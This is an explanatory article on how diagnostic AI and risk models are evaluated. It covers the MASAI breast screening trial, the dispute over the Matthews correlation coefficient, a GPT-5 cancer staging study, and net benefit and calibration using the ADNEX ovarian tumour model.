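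MASAI cannot yet separate the two contributions because the software did not analyse the images from the double-reading group. The trial's leader, Kristina Lång, told Allegretto that the team is now running the same software on those images to see whether AI support reduces false alarms on low-risk examinations and missed cancers on high-risk ones.

### Overdiagnosis

Overdiagnosis means finding a cancer that would never have harmed the woman, so she is treated for nothing. It is a serious objection to any procedure that finds more cancer, and MASAI's counts give it some support. The AI group had 76 more screen-detected cancers and only 11 fewer interval cancers. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives the difference in interval cancers as 0.21 per 1,000 women, with a confidence interval from −0.28 to 0.70. Even the top of that range would mean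 only about 37 fewer interval cancers, about half the number of extra screen-detected cancers. The rest of the extra cancers would have been found later or not at all. Of the 53 extra invasive cancers, 33 were grade I, the least aggressive grade.

Hernström and colleagues reply that each group had three low-grade in situ cancers of the ducts, the kind most likely to stay harmless. Of the 21 extra in situ cancers of the ducts, 12 were high-grade and nine intermediate. The AI group also had 16 triple-negative cancers, an aggressive type, compared with 6 in the other group. Gommers and colleagues add that the AI group had fewer large interval cancers (38 against 48), though they only describe this difference and do not test it. In *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel agrees and interprets the small, invasive, node-negative tumours as a sign of real benefit.

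The tumour types make it likely that a good part of the extra detection is early detection, but they cannot show how much. The next screening round, which Lång's team plans to study, will be more informative, because women whose cancers the radiologists found early should have fewer left to find.

### One country and one product

MASAI tested one AI product with one make of mammography machine at one reading centre, where most of the radiologists were experienced. Ignacio Miranda Gómez, a breast radiologist in Barcelona, raises most of these limits in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026), along with the lack of data on ethnicity. Swedish readers recall few women by international standards, about 2%, so false alarms had much more room to rise than to fall.

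In the trial's defence, Hernström and colleagues excluded no one eligible for screening, and they note that up to 35% of the invited population had an immigrant background. Lång and colleagues expect differences between AI systems to matter less than differences between radiologists. They also planned to store the trial's mammograms so that they could run updated software on them and compare its results with the known outcomes.

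Results elsewhere are a reason for caution in applying MASAI's findings to other settings. A Spanish study went further than MASAI by leaving low-risk mammograms without any human reader. Allegretto reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that radiologists read only about a third of the examinations. According to the study's abstract, reproduced by cancer.fr, cancer detection rose by 15.2%, from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000, but recalls rose by 14.8%, too much to meet the criterion for non-inferiority. Both increases occurred with ordinary digital mammography but not with tomosynthesis, which builds a three-dimensional image. When the British researchers connected Google's software to live screening at 12 sites, the images differed enough from the earlier ones to require a new threshold.

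A larger trial, EDITH, began in England in November 2026. It is due to include nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

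## The proposal to make the Matthews correlation the standard measure

In the Swedish screening trial, reading with and without AI support had almost the same accuracy, although the radiologists found 76 more cancers with it. But the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), calculated from the same counts, was higher with AI support (0.49) than without it (0.43). In a series of papers since 2020, Davide Chicco and Giuseppe Jurman have argued that studies of yes-or-no classifiers should adopt the MCC as their standard measure. Van Calster and colleagues call it "inadvisable" for models that support medical decisions. Both sides accept the arithmetic, and they disagree mainly about whether a measure may ignore how much harm each kind of error does.

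### An ordinary correlation

The MCC uses all four counts:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

*Performance metrics in machine learning* (2026) defines the MCC as the Pearson correlation between actual and predicted labels, the same statistic researchers use to relate height to weight. Each patient gets two numbers, one for their actual condition (1 if ill, 0 if healthy) and one for the classifier's call (1 if positive, 0 if negative). The MCC is the covariance of these two numbers across patients, divided by the product of their standard deviations.

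For numbers that can only be 0 or 1, the covariance is the share of patients with a 1 on both, minus the share that chance would produce. In the earlier example of 1,000 patients, 10% were ill and the classifier called 18% positive. If the calls had nothing to do with the disease, 1.8% of patients would be true positives. In fact 9% were, so the covariance is 0.09 − 0.018 = 0.072. The standard deviations are √(0.10 × 0.90) = 0.3 and √(0.18 × 0.82) = 0.3842, so the Matthews correlation is 0.072/(0.3 × 0.3842) = 0.62.

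An MCC of 1 means every call is right, 0 means the calls are unrelated to the disease, and −1 means every call is wrong. When half the patients are ill and half the calls are positive, the MCC equals twice the accuracy minus one, so an MCC of 0.80 means 90% of calls are right. The conversion is not this simple for other mixes.

Statisticians already knew this quantity as the phi coefficient. Chicco, Warrens and Jurman (2021), in *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is more informative than Cohen's kappa*, trace its use for classifiers to the biochemist Brian Matthews, who applied it in 1975 to predictions of an enzyme's structure. Machine-learning researchers began using it after 2000, and it spread when the FDA made it the main measure in two large projects on genetic tests.

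The MCC is undefined if a classifier gives every patient the same answer, because the formula then divides zero by zero. This is why the rule "scoliosis for everyone" had no MCC in the comparison of chatbots and residents. *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score* (Chicco and Jurman, 2020) solves this by replacing the empty cells with a tiny number and letting it shrink towards zero. The MCC then tends to 0, a sensible value for a rule that uses no information about the patient.

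### The case against accuracy, F1 and the AUC

Chicco and Jurman object to accuracy because a one-answer rule can score well on it, as in the scoliosis study. Their other target in the 2020 paper is the F1 score, which is popular in machine learning:

F1 = 2 × TP / (2 × TP + FP + FN)

F1 is the harmonic mean of sensitivity and PPV, an average that stays close to the lower of the two. It runs from 0 to 1. It leaves out true negatives, so a classifier can be wrong about every healthy patient and still score well. Suppose 91 of 100 patients are ill, and a classifier finds 90 of them but also calls all nine healthy patients ill. Its accuracy is 90% and its F1 is 0.95, but its MCC is −0.03, slightly below zero because the only patient it called healthy was ill.

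F1 also depends on which group researchers label "positive". In the example of 1,000 patients, the same software with the same errors has an F1 of 0.64 if disease is the positive class and 0.94 if health is. The MCC is 0.62 either way.

The scoliosis photographs show that this matters in practice. Calling everyone scoliotic ranks first by F1, at 0.865. ChatGPT is second at 0.852, although it cleared none of the 23 patients without scoliosis, and the two orthopaedic residents score 0.848 and 0.843. By MCC, both residents rank above both chatbots. An orthopaedic reporting guideline, *Standardised Transparent Orthopaedic Reporting and Modelling for AI (STORM‐AI)* (2026), nevertheless calls F1 and the MCC "particularly important for imbalanced datasets", as if they were interchangeable. It also asks researchers to justify their choice of measures by the clinical consequences of each error, which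 is better advice.

Chicco and Jurman (2023) later argued against the AUC in *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) should replace the ROC AUC*. They object, among other things, that the area under the curve includes the quarter of the plot where sensitivity and specificity are both below 50%, which supplies 30% of an AUC of 0.834 in their example. This objection is weak because any curve that stays above the chance line encloses that whole quarter. The quarter therefore adds the same 0.25 to the AUC of every useful classifier and cannot change their order.

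Their better point is that the AUC contains no information about predictive values. They trained the same kind of model on three public sets of patient records, repeating this 100 times on random splits of the data. They calculated the MCC at a threshold of 0.5.

| Patients | AUC | MCC | Weakest points at a threshold of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hepatitis C | 0.781 | 0.135 | PPV almost zero |
| Chronic kidney disease | 0.875 | 0.128 | Low specificity |
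| Liver cancer | 0.657 | 0.144 | NPV almost zero |

The AUC describes how well a model ranks patients, while the MCC describes its calls at one threshold. Someone who saw only the kidney model's AUC of 0.875 might think that it was ready for use. But a high AUC with a low MCC can mean that the model ranks patients well and 0.5 is the wrong threshold, and a reader who saw only the MCC might then reject a usable model. Chicco and Jurman themselves call 0.5 a heuristic. Van Calster and colleagues reply that there are no grounds for calling the AUC misleading, since it was meant to measure only ranking, though they agree that it does not fully describe a model's performance.

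### What a high MCC guarantees

The main argument for the MCC is that a high value is possible only if sensitivity, specificity, PPV and NPV are all high. This follows from a relationship that Chicco, Tötsch and Jurman (2021), in *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is more reliable than balanced accuracy*, derive:

MCC² = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × (PPV + NPV − 1)

Neither bracket can exceed 1. If the MCC is 0.9, the product is 0.81, so each bracket must be at least 0.81. No single rate can exceed 1 either, so each of the four rates must also be at least 0.81. A high accuracy, F1 or AUC does not guarantee a comparable minimum for all four.

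However, the guarantee weakens quickly as the MCC falls. Each rate must be at least the square of the MCC, which is 64% for an MCC of 0.8 and only 25% for an MCC of 0.5. Most of the values in this section are lower than 0.8. A low MCC also doesn't show which of the four rates is low, so Chicco and Jurman recommend always reporting all four beside it.

### Why values from different populations are not comparable

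The formula can be rearranged to separate the classifier from the mix of patients. Let p be the prevalence and q the share of patients whom the classifier calls positive. True positives make up p × sensitivity of all patients, so the covariance is p × sensitivity − p × q, or p × (sensitivity − q). Positive calls come from both ill and healthy patients:

q = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)

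Putting this expression in place of q turns (sensitivity − q) into (1 − p) × (sensitivity + specificity − 1). The covariance is therefore p(1 − p) × (sensitivity + specificity − 1). Dividing it by the two standard deviations, √(p(1 − p)) and √(q(1 − q)), gives:

MCC = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × √(p(1 − p) / (q(1 − q)))

Only the square root contains the prevalence. For a classifier with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, the first factor is always 0.80, and the MCC changes as follows:

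| Prevalence (p) | Share called positive (q) | Square root | MCC | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 1.00 | 0.80 | 90% |
| 10% | 18% | 0.78 | 0.62 | 50% |
| 1% | 10.8% | 0.32 | 0.26 | 8.3% |

The MCC falls because a growing share of the positive calls are wrong, and in that sense it describes how the classifier would do in each clinic. But a reader who sees an MCC of 0.26 in one study and 0.40 in another cannot tell which classifier is better. A much worse classifier than the first, with 70% sensitivity and 70% specificity, would score 0.40 if half the patients were ill. For any classifier that makes both false positive and false negative errors, the MCC approaches zero as the disease becomes very rare or very common.

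Chicco and colleagues accept this limit. They note that the prevalence in a medical test set is often arbitrary, because researchers take patients from a clinic and add a healthy control group whose size they choose. In that case, they write, it might be best to ignore the MCC. They also make exceptions for comparing classifiers on different datasets and for judging how far a classifier is from random guessing. For these two tasks they prefer sensitivity + specificity − 1, which does not depend on the prevalence.

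Guidelines do not always include the exceptions. The European Society of Medical Imaging Informatics has a paper on AI metrics in the *ESR Essentials* series, separate from the breast-imaging recommendations, that describes the MCC as robust and more truthful than accuracy or F1. It lists PPV, NPV, accuracy and F1 as the measures that depend on prevalence, but leaves out the MCC, which also does. A reader could easily conclude that an MCC measured in a hospital would be the same in a screening programme.

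### Two errors with the same weight

The MCC does not change if the numbers of missed patients and false alarms are swapped. Chicco and colleagues present it as a strength that the MCC also stays the same when the positive and negative classes swap names. This is a strength in many fields, but in medicine a missed cancer and an unnecessary further test are not interchangeable.

The table gives the errors per 1,000 patients, at two prevalences, for a classifier with 95% sensitivity and 85% specificity and for one with those values swapped.

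| Prevalence | Sensitivity | Specificity | Missed patients | False alarms | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 85% | 25 | 75 | 0.80 |
| 50% | 85% | 95% | 75 | 25 | 0.80 |
| 10% | 95% | 85% | 5 | 135 | 0.57 |
| 10% | 85% | 95% | 15 | 45 | 0.71 |

When half the patients are ill, the two classifiers have the same MCC, although one misses three times as many patients as the other. When 10% are ill, the one that misses more patients has a clearly higher MCC because it raises 90 fewer false alarms. Whether avoiding those false alarms justifies missing more patients depends on the disease and on what follows a positive result. It probably doesn't if the next step is a quick sputum test, but it might if the next step is major surgery.

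Chicco and Jurman call the MCC the most informative measure when positive and negative cases are equally important in the study. They allow that F1 or other measures may suit studies where one group matters more, but they still want researchers to include the MCC. Van Calster and colleagues write that sensitivity and specificity are almost never equally important in medicine. If they are right, diagnostic studies rarely meet Chicco and Jurman's condition.

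### The objection that a wrong model can win

Van Calster and colleagues also have a more general objection, which applies to accuracy, balanced accuracy, kappa and F1 as well as the MCC. They call a measure proper if, on average, no model can score better on it than one that gives every patient the correct probability of disease. The MCC at a fixed threshold is not proper, and their simulation shows that it can fail badly.

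They invented a disease with a prevalence of about 30% and a formula that gives each patient's true risk. They then made ten altered versions of the formula and tested all eleven on 2,000 simulated datasets of 1,000 patients each, with a decision threshold of 10%. The true formula had an average MCC of 0.190. Six of the ten altered versions scored higher, and the best reached 0.338. That version underestimated most risks, so a patient with a true risk of 30% received an estimate of about 6% and fell below the threshold.

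The published averages imply that among 1,000 patients, about 304 of them ill, the true formula would miss about 8 and raise about 580 false alarms, while the altered one would miss about 125 and raise about 170. A threshold of 10% means that doctors accept up to nine false alarms to find one more ill patient. The altered formula avoids fewer than four false alarms for each additional patient it misses, so by the doctors' standard it is much worse. Net benefit, which uses that standard to weigh false alarms against ill patients found, is 0.231 for the true formula and 0.161 for the altered one.

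The same thing happened on a smaller scale with a real model for ovarian tumours. Its risk estimates were too low for the women in the study. Correcting them lowered the MCC from 0.625 to 0.480, while net benefit stayed at 0.44.

Van Calster and colleagues add that the value of an MCC is hard to interpret. They also argue that researchers worry too much about unequal group sizes, the problem that made the MCC popular, because correcting for how rare a disease is doesn't account for how harmful it is to miss. Of the 32 measures they review, only F1 fails both of their tests. It is improper, and it mixes statistical performance with a hidden judgement that true negatives don't matter. They make no claim about tasks such as finding lesions in an image, where it is unclear what a true negative would be. The review has since appeared in *The Lancet Digital Health* as a Viewpoint titled *Evaluation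 of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025).

Chicco and Jurman published their papers before this critique, so they do not answer it. They come closest when comparing the MCC with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome. There, Chicco and colleagues acknowledge that the Brier score is strictly proper but still recommend the MCC for judging yes-or-no classifications.

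The MCC can be partly defended. Some classifiers, including most chatbots, give only an answer, so there are no probabilities to get right. Sensitivity, specificity and the predictive values are also improper, but Van Calster and colleagues accept them as descriptions if researchers report them in pairs. By the same reasoning, the MCC is acceptable as a description of calls that a classifier has already made. It becomes dangerous when developers use it to choose a model or a threshold, because they may end up with something like the altered formula. The objection about unequal harms applies to both uses.

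### The MCC in a test of GPT-5

Maruyama, Toyama and colleagues (2026) used the MCC as its supporters intend in *Evaluation of GPT-5 for Esophageal Cancer Staging Using Fluorodeoxyglucose Positron Emission Tomography*, a study from Tohoku University Hospital in Japan. Six OpenAI models and four doctors judged how far cancer of the oesophagus had spread in 120 consecutive patients. For each patient, every rater saw one front-view image of a PET scan, which shows tissue that takes up a lot of sugar, and was told where the main tumour lay. The reference standard was the original report by specialists who had the full scans and the clinical information.

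One task was to determine whether the cancer had spread to distant parts of the body, as it had in 27 patients. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

| Rater | Patients with spread found (of 27) | False alarms (of 93) | Accuracy | Cohen's kappa | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1 | 2 | 77% | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 4 | 4 | 78% | 0.14 | 0.18 |
| Nuclear medicine specialist | 9 | 9 | 78% | 0.27 | 0.28 |
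| First radiology resident | 15 | 16 | 77% | 0.36 | 0.37 |
| Second radiology resident | 15 | 8 | 83% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Surgeon | 14 | 5 | 85% | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| "No spread" for everyone | 0 | 0 | 78% | 0 | undefined |

GPT-5 and the first resident each classified 92 patients correctly, so their accuracy was the same. But GPT-5 missed 26 of the 27 patients with distant spread, while the resident missed 12, and their MCCs were 0.04 and 0.37. On average, the doctors' accuracy was 80% and the models' was 77%, a difference that was not quite statistically significant. Maruyama and colleagues took the models' high accuracy and low MCC as confirmation that the models mostly succeeded by calling patients negative.

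The MCC was a useful warning here, but other numbers in the same table also revealed the problem. Cohen's kappa is almost identical to the MCC for every rater. GPT-5's sensitivity of 4% makes the problem obvious and, unlike the MCC and kappa, shows that the model missed 96% of positive cases.

The MCC is harder to defend for cancer in the abdominal lymph nodes, where GPT-5 scored 0.20 and the older model o1 scored 0.14. GPT-5 missed 30 of the 35 affected patients and raised 3 false alarms, while o1 missed 13 and raised 40. Neither is good enough to use. But Maruyama and colleagues warn that missed spread could lead doctors to leave out chemotherapy or to operate in vain, and given that risk it is far from clear that GPT-5 did better.

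The study also shows that MCCs are hard to compare between populations in which the disease is more or less common. The surgeon found 52% of the patients with distant spread, with a specificity of 95% and an MCC of 0.53. AI-supported reading in the Swedish breast screening trial had a much better sensitivity (80.5%) and specificity (98.5%), but an MCC of only 0.49. Its MCC was lower because fewer than 1% of the Swedish women had breast cancer, whereas 22.5% of the Japanese patients had distant spread.

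Maruyama and colleagues gave confidence intervals for accuracy, sensitivity and specificity but not for the MCC, which needed one most. GPT-5's MCC is based on only three positive calls. It would have been −0.07 if the model had missed the one patient it found, and 0.12 if it had found one more. The paper's text also gives sensitivities as fractions of all 120 patients, so GPT-4 Turbo's 15% appears as 18/120. The correct fraction is 4/27, which makes the uncertainty much easier to see.

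### When to report it, and beside what

The MCC is most useful for comparing several classifiers on the same patients, when those patients resemble the ones the software will be used on and false positives and false negatives do roughly similar harm. It is also a quick check on a high accuracy, especially for software that gives only yes-or-no answers. For example, an accuracy of 77% with an MCC of 0.04 is a reason to look at the counts.

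The Matthews correlation should not be the main result of a diagnostic study, and researchers should not use it to set a threshold or to compare their software's results with results from another population. In a case-control study, where the researchers choose the prevalence, they should either leave it out or recalculate it for the prevalence expected in practice, using the formula above.

A paper that reports the MCC should also give its confidence interval, the prevalence, the classification threshold, and the sensitivity, specificity, PPV and NPV, which help show why an MCC is low. If one kind of error is clearly worse than the other, net benefit is the better basis for deciding whether to use the software. The paper also has to explain how it treated inconclusive outputs, since the MCC formula does not include them. If space is short, the four confusion-matrix counts should take priority,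 because readers can calculate the MCC from them but cannot recover them from the MCC.

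## Weighing missed cancers against false alarms in ovarian tumours

The MCC gives a missed cancer the same weight as a false alarm, which is hard to defend when the disease is ovarian cancer. If doctors mistake a cancer for a benign tumour, the woman may have too limited an operation, possibly at a hospital without specialist cancer surgeons. If they mistake a benign tumour for a cancer, she may have a bigger operation than she needs. Van Calster and colleagues use this decision as the worked example in their guidance on performance measures, using the ADNEX model, whose MCC fell when they corrected its risk estimates.

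### The ADNEX model

ADNEX (Assessment of Different Neoplasias in the adnexa) estimates the probability that a mass on or beside an ovary is malignant. It is a regression formula with nine inputs: the woman's age, the type of hospital, the level of the protein CA125 in her blood, and six ultrasound features, such as the size of the mass and how much of it is solid. A second version omits CA125. Barreñada, Ledger and colleagues (2024) reviewed 47 studies of the model in *ADNEX risk prediction model for diagnosis of ovarian cancer*. They note that national guidelines in several countries include it and that some manufacturers build it into their ultrasound machines.

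The developers fitted the formula to data from 5,909 women who joined their studies between 1999 and 2012. Van Calster and colleagues applied it to 894 women from a later study. All of them had surgery, and 434 (49%) had a malignant tumour. At a threshold of 10%, which experts often recommend, ADNEX classified 578 women as high-risk, and 414 of them had cancer. It classified the other 316 as low-risk, and 20 of them had cancer. Its sensitivity was therefore 95.4% and its specificity 64.3%. More than a third of the women with benign tumours (164 of 460) would have been candidates for advanced surgery.

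### What a threshold of 10% means

Suppose a doctor is considering advanced surgery for a woman whose probability of cancer is p. If she has cancer, the operation brings a benefit B compared with a limited one. If she does not, it does a harm H. On average the operation is worthwhile when p × B is greater than (1 − p) × H. The threshold t is the probability at which the two sides are equal, so:

t / (1 − t) = H / B

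At a threshold of 10% this ratio is 1/9. Among ten women who each have a 10% risk, on average one has cancer, and the doctor considers it just worthwhile to operate on all ten. Choosing 10% therefore means accepting up to nine false alarms to find one more cancer. This limit applies to women whose risk is right at the threshold. Among all the women it flagged, ADNEX raised only 0.4 false alarms for each cancer it found, because many of them had risks far above 10%.

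Van Calster and colleagues report risk thresholds of 5% to 40% from discussions with clinicians in different countries. A doctor using 5% accepts 19 false alarms per cancer found, while one using 40% accepts 1.5. The right threshold also depends on the decision. Barreñada and colleagues suggest 10% for choosing between surgery at a local hospital and referral to a cancer centre, but about 1% for deciding whether a woman can safely have follow-up scans instead of surgery.

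Researchers who pick a threshold on statistical grounds make the same kind of judgement without stating it. A common method is to choose the threshold that maximises the Youden index (sensitivity + specificity − 1), which ignores the harm of the disease and the operation. For a model with correct probabilities, this sets the threshold at the prevalence. Among the 894 women, the threshold would be 49%, which means accepting about one false alarm per cancer. In a screening programme with a prevalence of 1%, it would be 1%, which means accepting 99 false alarms per cancer.

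### Net benefit

Net benefit uses the threshold twice, first to sort the patients and then to weigh the errors:

Net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × t/(1 − t)

Here n is the number of patients. In *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019) compare the formula to the accounts of a wine importer who buys in euros and sells in dollars. True positives are like income, false positives are like expenditure, and the threshold sets the exchange rate.

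For ADNEX at 10%, net benefit is 414/894 − (164/894) × 1/9, or 0.443. This is as good as finding 443 cancers per 1,000 women with no false alarms. The highest possible value is the prevalence, here 0.485, which a model would reach only by finding every cancer without a false alarm.

A net benefit means little except in comparison with what doctors could do without the model. The two standard comparisons are treating every patient as high-risk ("treat all") and treating no patient as high-risk ("treat none").

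| Strategy, at a threshold of 10% | Cancers found (of 434) | False alarms (of 460) | Accuracy | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADNEX | 414 | 164 | 79.4% | 0.443 |
| Advanced surgery for all | 434 | 460 | 48.5% | 0.428 |
| Advanced surgery for none | 0 | 0 | 51.5% | 0 |

Ranked by accuracy, advanced surgery for nobody comes slightly ahead of advanced surgery for everybody, which few surgeons would accept. By net benefit, ADNEX beats surgery for all by 0.014, equivalent to detecting 14 more cancers per 1,000 women. The same gain can be expressed as unnecessary operations avoided. Compared with surgery for all, ADNEX would spare 296 women an unnecessary advanced operation but miss 20 cancers. If one missed cancer counts as much as nine unnecessary operations, the missed cancers offset 180 of the spared operations, leaving a net 116, or about 13 per 100 women. Vickers and colleagues recommend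 reporting operations avoided when the usual practice is to intervene on everyone.

The gain is small because nearly half of these women had cancer, so operating on all of them was already a reasonable policy at this threshold. Net benefit, like the MCC, changes with prevalence, so the 0.443 is not comparable with a net benefit from another population. Barreñada and colleagues' pooled estimate for ADNEX is much lower, at 0.28, but the pooled sensitivity of 94% and specificity of 77% would produce that figure if only about 32% of the women had cancer.

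### When the better model depends on the threshold

Suppose researchers test two classifiers on the same 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have cancer. Both give only yes-or-no answers.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Cancers missed | False alarms | Accuracy | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 95% | 80% | 5 | 180 | 81.5% | 0.50 |
| Model B | 85% | 95% | 15 | 45 | 94.0% | 0.71 |

Accuracy and the MCC both favour B by a wide margin. Net benefit favours B at some thresholds and A at others:

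| Threshold | False alarms accepted per cancer | Treat all | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 0.0909 | **0.0932** | 0.0845 |
| 5% | 19 | 0.0526 | **0.0855** | 0.0826 |
| 10% | 9 | 0 | 0.0750 | **0.0800** |
| 20% | 4 | −0.1250 | 0.0500 | **0.0738** |

Model A finds ten more cancers than B and raises 135 more false alarms, which is 13.5 false alarms for each extra cancer. A doctor who would accept 19 false alarms per extra cancer should use A, and one who would accept only nine should use B. The better choice changes from A to B at a threshold of 1/14.5, or 6.9%. Accuracy and the MCC cannot show this because neither formula includes the threshold.

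A decision curve plots net benefit against the threshold, with a line for each model and for the two default strategies. In this example, treating everyone is best below 0.7%, A is best from there to 6.9%, B is best up to 65%, and treating no one is best above that. A and B each flag the same patients at every threshold. If a model gives probabilities, moving the threshold also changes which patients it flags, so each point on its curve needs new counts.

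Only the part of the curve that covers reasonable risk thresholds matters. In their example of men with a raised result on a blood test for prostate cancer, Vickers and colleagues stop the curve at 20% because they think it unreasonable to require a higher risk before a biopsy. Using their model is better than biopsying every man unless the threshold is below 2% or 3%. Such a low threshold would be hard to justify for a prostate biopsy, which is painful and can cause sepsis, but it might suit a skin cancer biopsy.

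### ADNEX against an older score

The same calculation can settle a choice between two tests. The 2022 review *Diagnostic Models Combining Clinical Information, Ultrasound and Biochemical Markers for Ovarian Cancer* describes the Risk of Malignancy Index (RMI), a score from 1990, as the standard test in Britain. It found that ADNEX detects more cancers than the RMI but also gives more false alarms, and it raises the question of whether ADNEX or another newer test should replace the RMI. Sensitivity and specificity alone cannot answer this, because ADNEX is more sensitive but less specific.

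Van Calster, Valentin and colleagues (2020), in *Validation of models to diagnose ovarian cancer*, compared the two in 4,905 women at 17 centres, including women who had only follow-up scans and no surgery. About 20% had a malignant tumour. ADNEX with CA125 had a sensitivity of 91% and a specificity of 85% at a threshold of 10%. The RMI, at its usual cut-off of 200 points, had 60% and 95%. For 1,000 women with 200 cancers, these percentages give:

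| | Cancers missed | False alarms | Accuracy | Net benefit at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADNEX | 18 | 120 | 86.2% | 0.169 |
| RMI | 80 | 40 | 88.0% | 0.116 |
| Refer everyone to a cancer centre | 0 | 800 | 20.0% | 0.111 |

The RMI has the higher accuracy, although it misses more than four times as many cancers. At a threshold of 10%, the RMI is hardly better than referring everyone. ADNEX finds 62 more cancers than the RMI and raises 80 more false alarms, or 1.3 extra false alarms per extra cancer found. A health service would prefer the RMI at 200 points only if it believed that missing a cancer is less than 1.3 times as bad as an unnecessary referral.

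Van Calster, Valentin and colleagues also found that an RMI score of 200 corresponded to a cancer risk of about 45% to 50%. Doctors who use that score as the threshold for referral are treating a missed cancer as hardly worse than a false alarm, though probably no one chose that weighting deliberately.

The developers of ADNEX took part in this study, and the outcome was uncertain for 10% of the women, so the researchers estimated it statistically. *Head-to-head comparison of the RMI and ADNEX models* (2025) does not remove the doubt, because it rated most of the 11 studies it pooled, which covered 8,271 tumours, as having a high risk of bias. Still, the difference in missed cancers is so large that modest errors would not reverse the ranking at the 10% risk threshold.

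### Why the probabilities have to be right

A threshold of 10% means nine false alarms per cancer only if 10% of patients with an estimated risk of 10% have cancer. A model whose estimates match the observed proportions is well calibrated. To check this, researchers plot the share of patients who have cancer against the estimated risk, either by grouping patients with similar estimates or by fitting a smooth curve. A perfectly calibrated model gives a diagonal line.

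ADNEX's curve for the 894 women lay almost entirely above the diagonal, so its estimates were too low. It predicted about 353 cancers, but there were 434. On average, the odds of cancer were about 2.2 times as high as the model estimated, so a woman with an estimate of 10% had a risk of roughly 20%. Doctors using the 10% threshold would have believed they were accepting nine false alarms per cancer when they were accepting about four. To act at a true risk of 10%, they would have needed a threshold of about 5%.

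Van Calster and colleagues corrected the estimates by fitting a new formula to the old ones. Based on the published percentages, the correction moved another 118 women above the same 10% threshold for high risk, 13 of whom had cancer. Sensitivity rose from 95.4% to 98.4%, while specificity fell from 64.3% to 41.5% and accuracy from 79.4% to 69.1%. Net benefit hardly changed because 11% of these women had cancer, which is close to the 10% at which the benefit and harm of surgery balance. The researchers tested the correction on the same women they used to fit it, so it would probably perform slightly worse elsewhere.

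Wrong probabilities can make a model worse than using no model. *Decision curve analysis* (2023) describes two models that predict prostate cancer. The one with the higher AUC (0.67 against 0.61) was somewhat miscalibrated, so the AUCs alone could not show which was better for deciding whether to do a biopsy. Vickers and colleagues cite a prostate model that underestimated risk so much that it had a lower net benefit than doing a biopsy on every man at elevated risk.

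Several other studies also found that ADNEX underestimates risk. *Diagnostic tests for ovarian cancer in premenopausal women with non-specific symptoms (ROCkeTS)*, from January 2026, found that ADNEX had the highest AUC of the tests it compared, at 0.89, but that its risk estimates were too low. In *Comparative Diagnostic Performance of IOTA Simple Rules*, an August 2026 study of women who had surgery, the error was about as large as among the 894. In the 2020 study of 4,905 women, the error was small overall, but ADNEX overestimated the risk in women who had follow-up scans. Calibration also varied between centres. A hospital that plans to use the 10% threshold should therefore first compare ADNEX's estimates with the outcomes of its own patients.

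Of the 47 studies that Barreñada and colleagues reviewed, only four assessed calibration, while 34 reported the AUC, which does not change if all the predicted probabilities are off by the same amount.

### The review of 32 measures

Van Calster and colleagues sort 32 performance measures into five domains and apply two tests to each. The first is whether the measure is proper, which the MCC is not. The second is whether it either describes statistical performance alone or explicitly weighs the two kinds of error. Seventeen measures pass both.

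| Domain | What it asks | Recommended | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | Do ill patients get higher estimates than healthy ones? | AUC | Area under the precision–recall curve, partial AUC |
| Calibration | Do the estimates match the observed proportions? | Calibration plot | None |
| Overall performance | How close are the estimates to the outcomes? | Plot of the estimates for ill and healthy patients | Discrimination slope, mean absolute prediction error |
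| Classification | Are patients on the right side of the threshold? | None | Accuracy, balanced accuracy, Youden index, diagnostic odds ratio, kappa, F1, MCC |
| Clinical utility | Does the model lead to better decisions? | Net benefit with a decision curve, or expected cost with a cost curve | None |

Expected cost is the sum of missed cancers and false alarms per patient tested, each weighted by its seriousness. Net benefit is calculated at a chosen threshold, whereas expected cost is used to find the threshold that minimises this sum. When a missed cancer was weighted nine times as heavily as a false alarm, the best threshold for the uncorrected ADNEX model was 6%, another sign that its estimates were too low.

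Choosing a threshold implies that one error is worse than the other, but the classification measures don't take that judgement into account, so they fail the first test. The precision–recall curve, which plots PPV against sensitivity, fails the second because it leaves out true negatives. The partial AUC, which counts only the part of the ROC curve where sensitivity or specificity reaches a required minimum, also fails the second. A requirement of, say, at least 90% sensitivity could mean a threshold of 2% in one population and 30% in another, which would imply very different judgements about false alarms.

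The other measures, including the Brier score and single-number summaries of calibration, are acceptable but not essential. A single number can hide the fact that a model underestimates low risks and overestimates high ones, so the reviewers prefer a calibration plot. They also cite an early rule of thumb that a validation study needs at least 100 to 200 patients in its smaller group. Only 14 of the 36 studies eligible for Barreñada and colleagues' pooled analysis had at least 100 benign and 100 malignant tumours. The published version, *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models*, keeps the same four recommendations.

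These recommendations suit models that give probabilities. For software that outputs only yes or no, the AUC and the two plots are of little or no use, and only net benefit still works well. The reviewers also make sensitivity, specificity and the predictive values optional, which goes too far for a diagnostic report. A doctor cannot tell from a net benefit of 0.443 that ADNEX missed 20 cancers, and a reader who prefers another weighting needs the counts to recalculate net benefit.

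### Objections to net benefit

One objection is that nobody knows the right threshold. *Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning*, a paper on breast irradiation, traces the formula to Peirce's calculation of profit and loss and notes that these are usually impossible to measure in medicine. Vickers and colleagues reply that a model is useless without a threshold, because a risk estimate of 40% cannot guide a decision if nobody can say whether 40% is high or low. Net benefit also requires only the ratio of harm to benefit, not the size of either.

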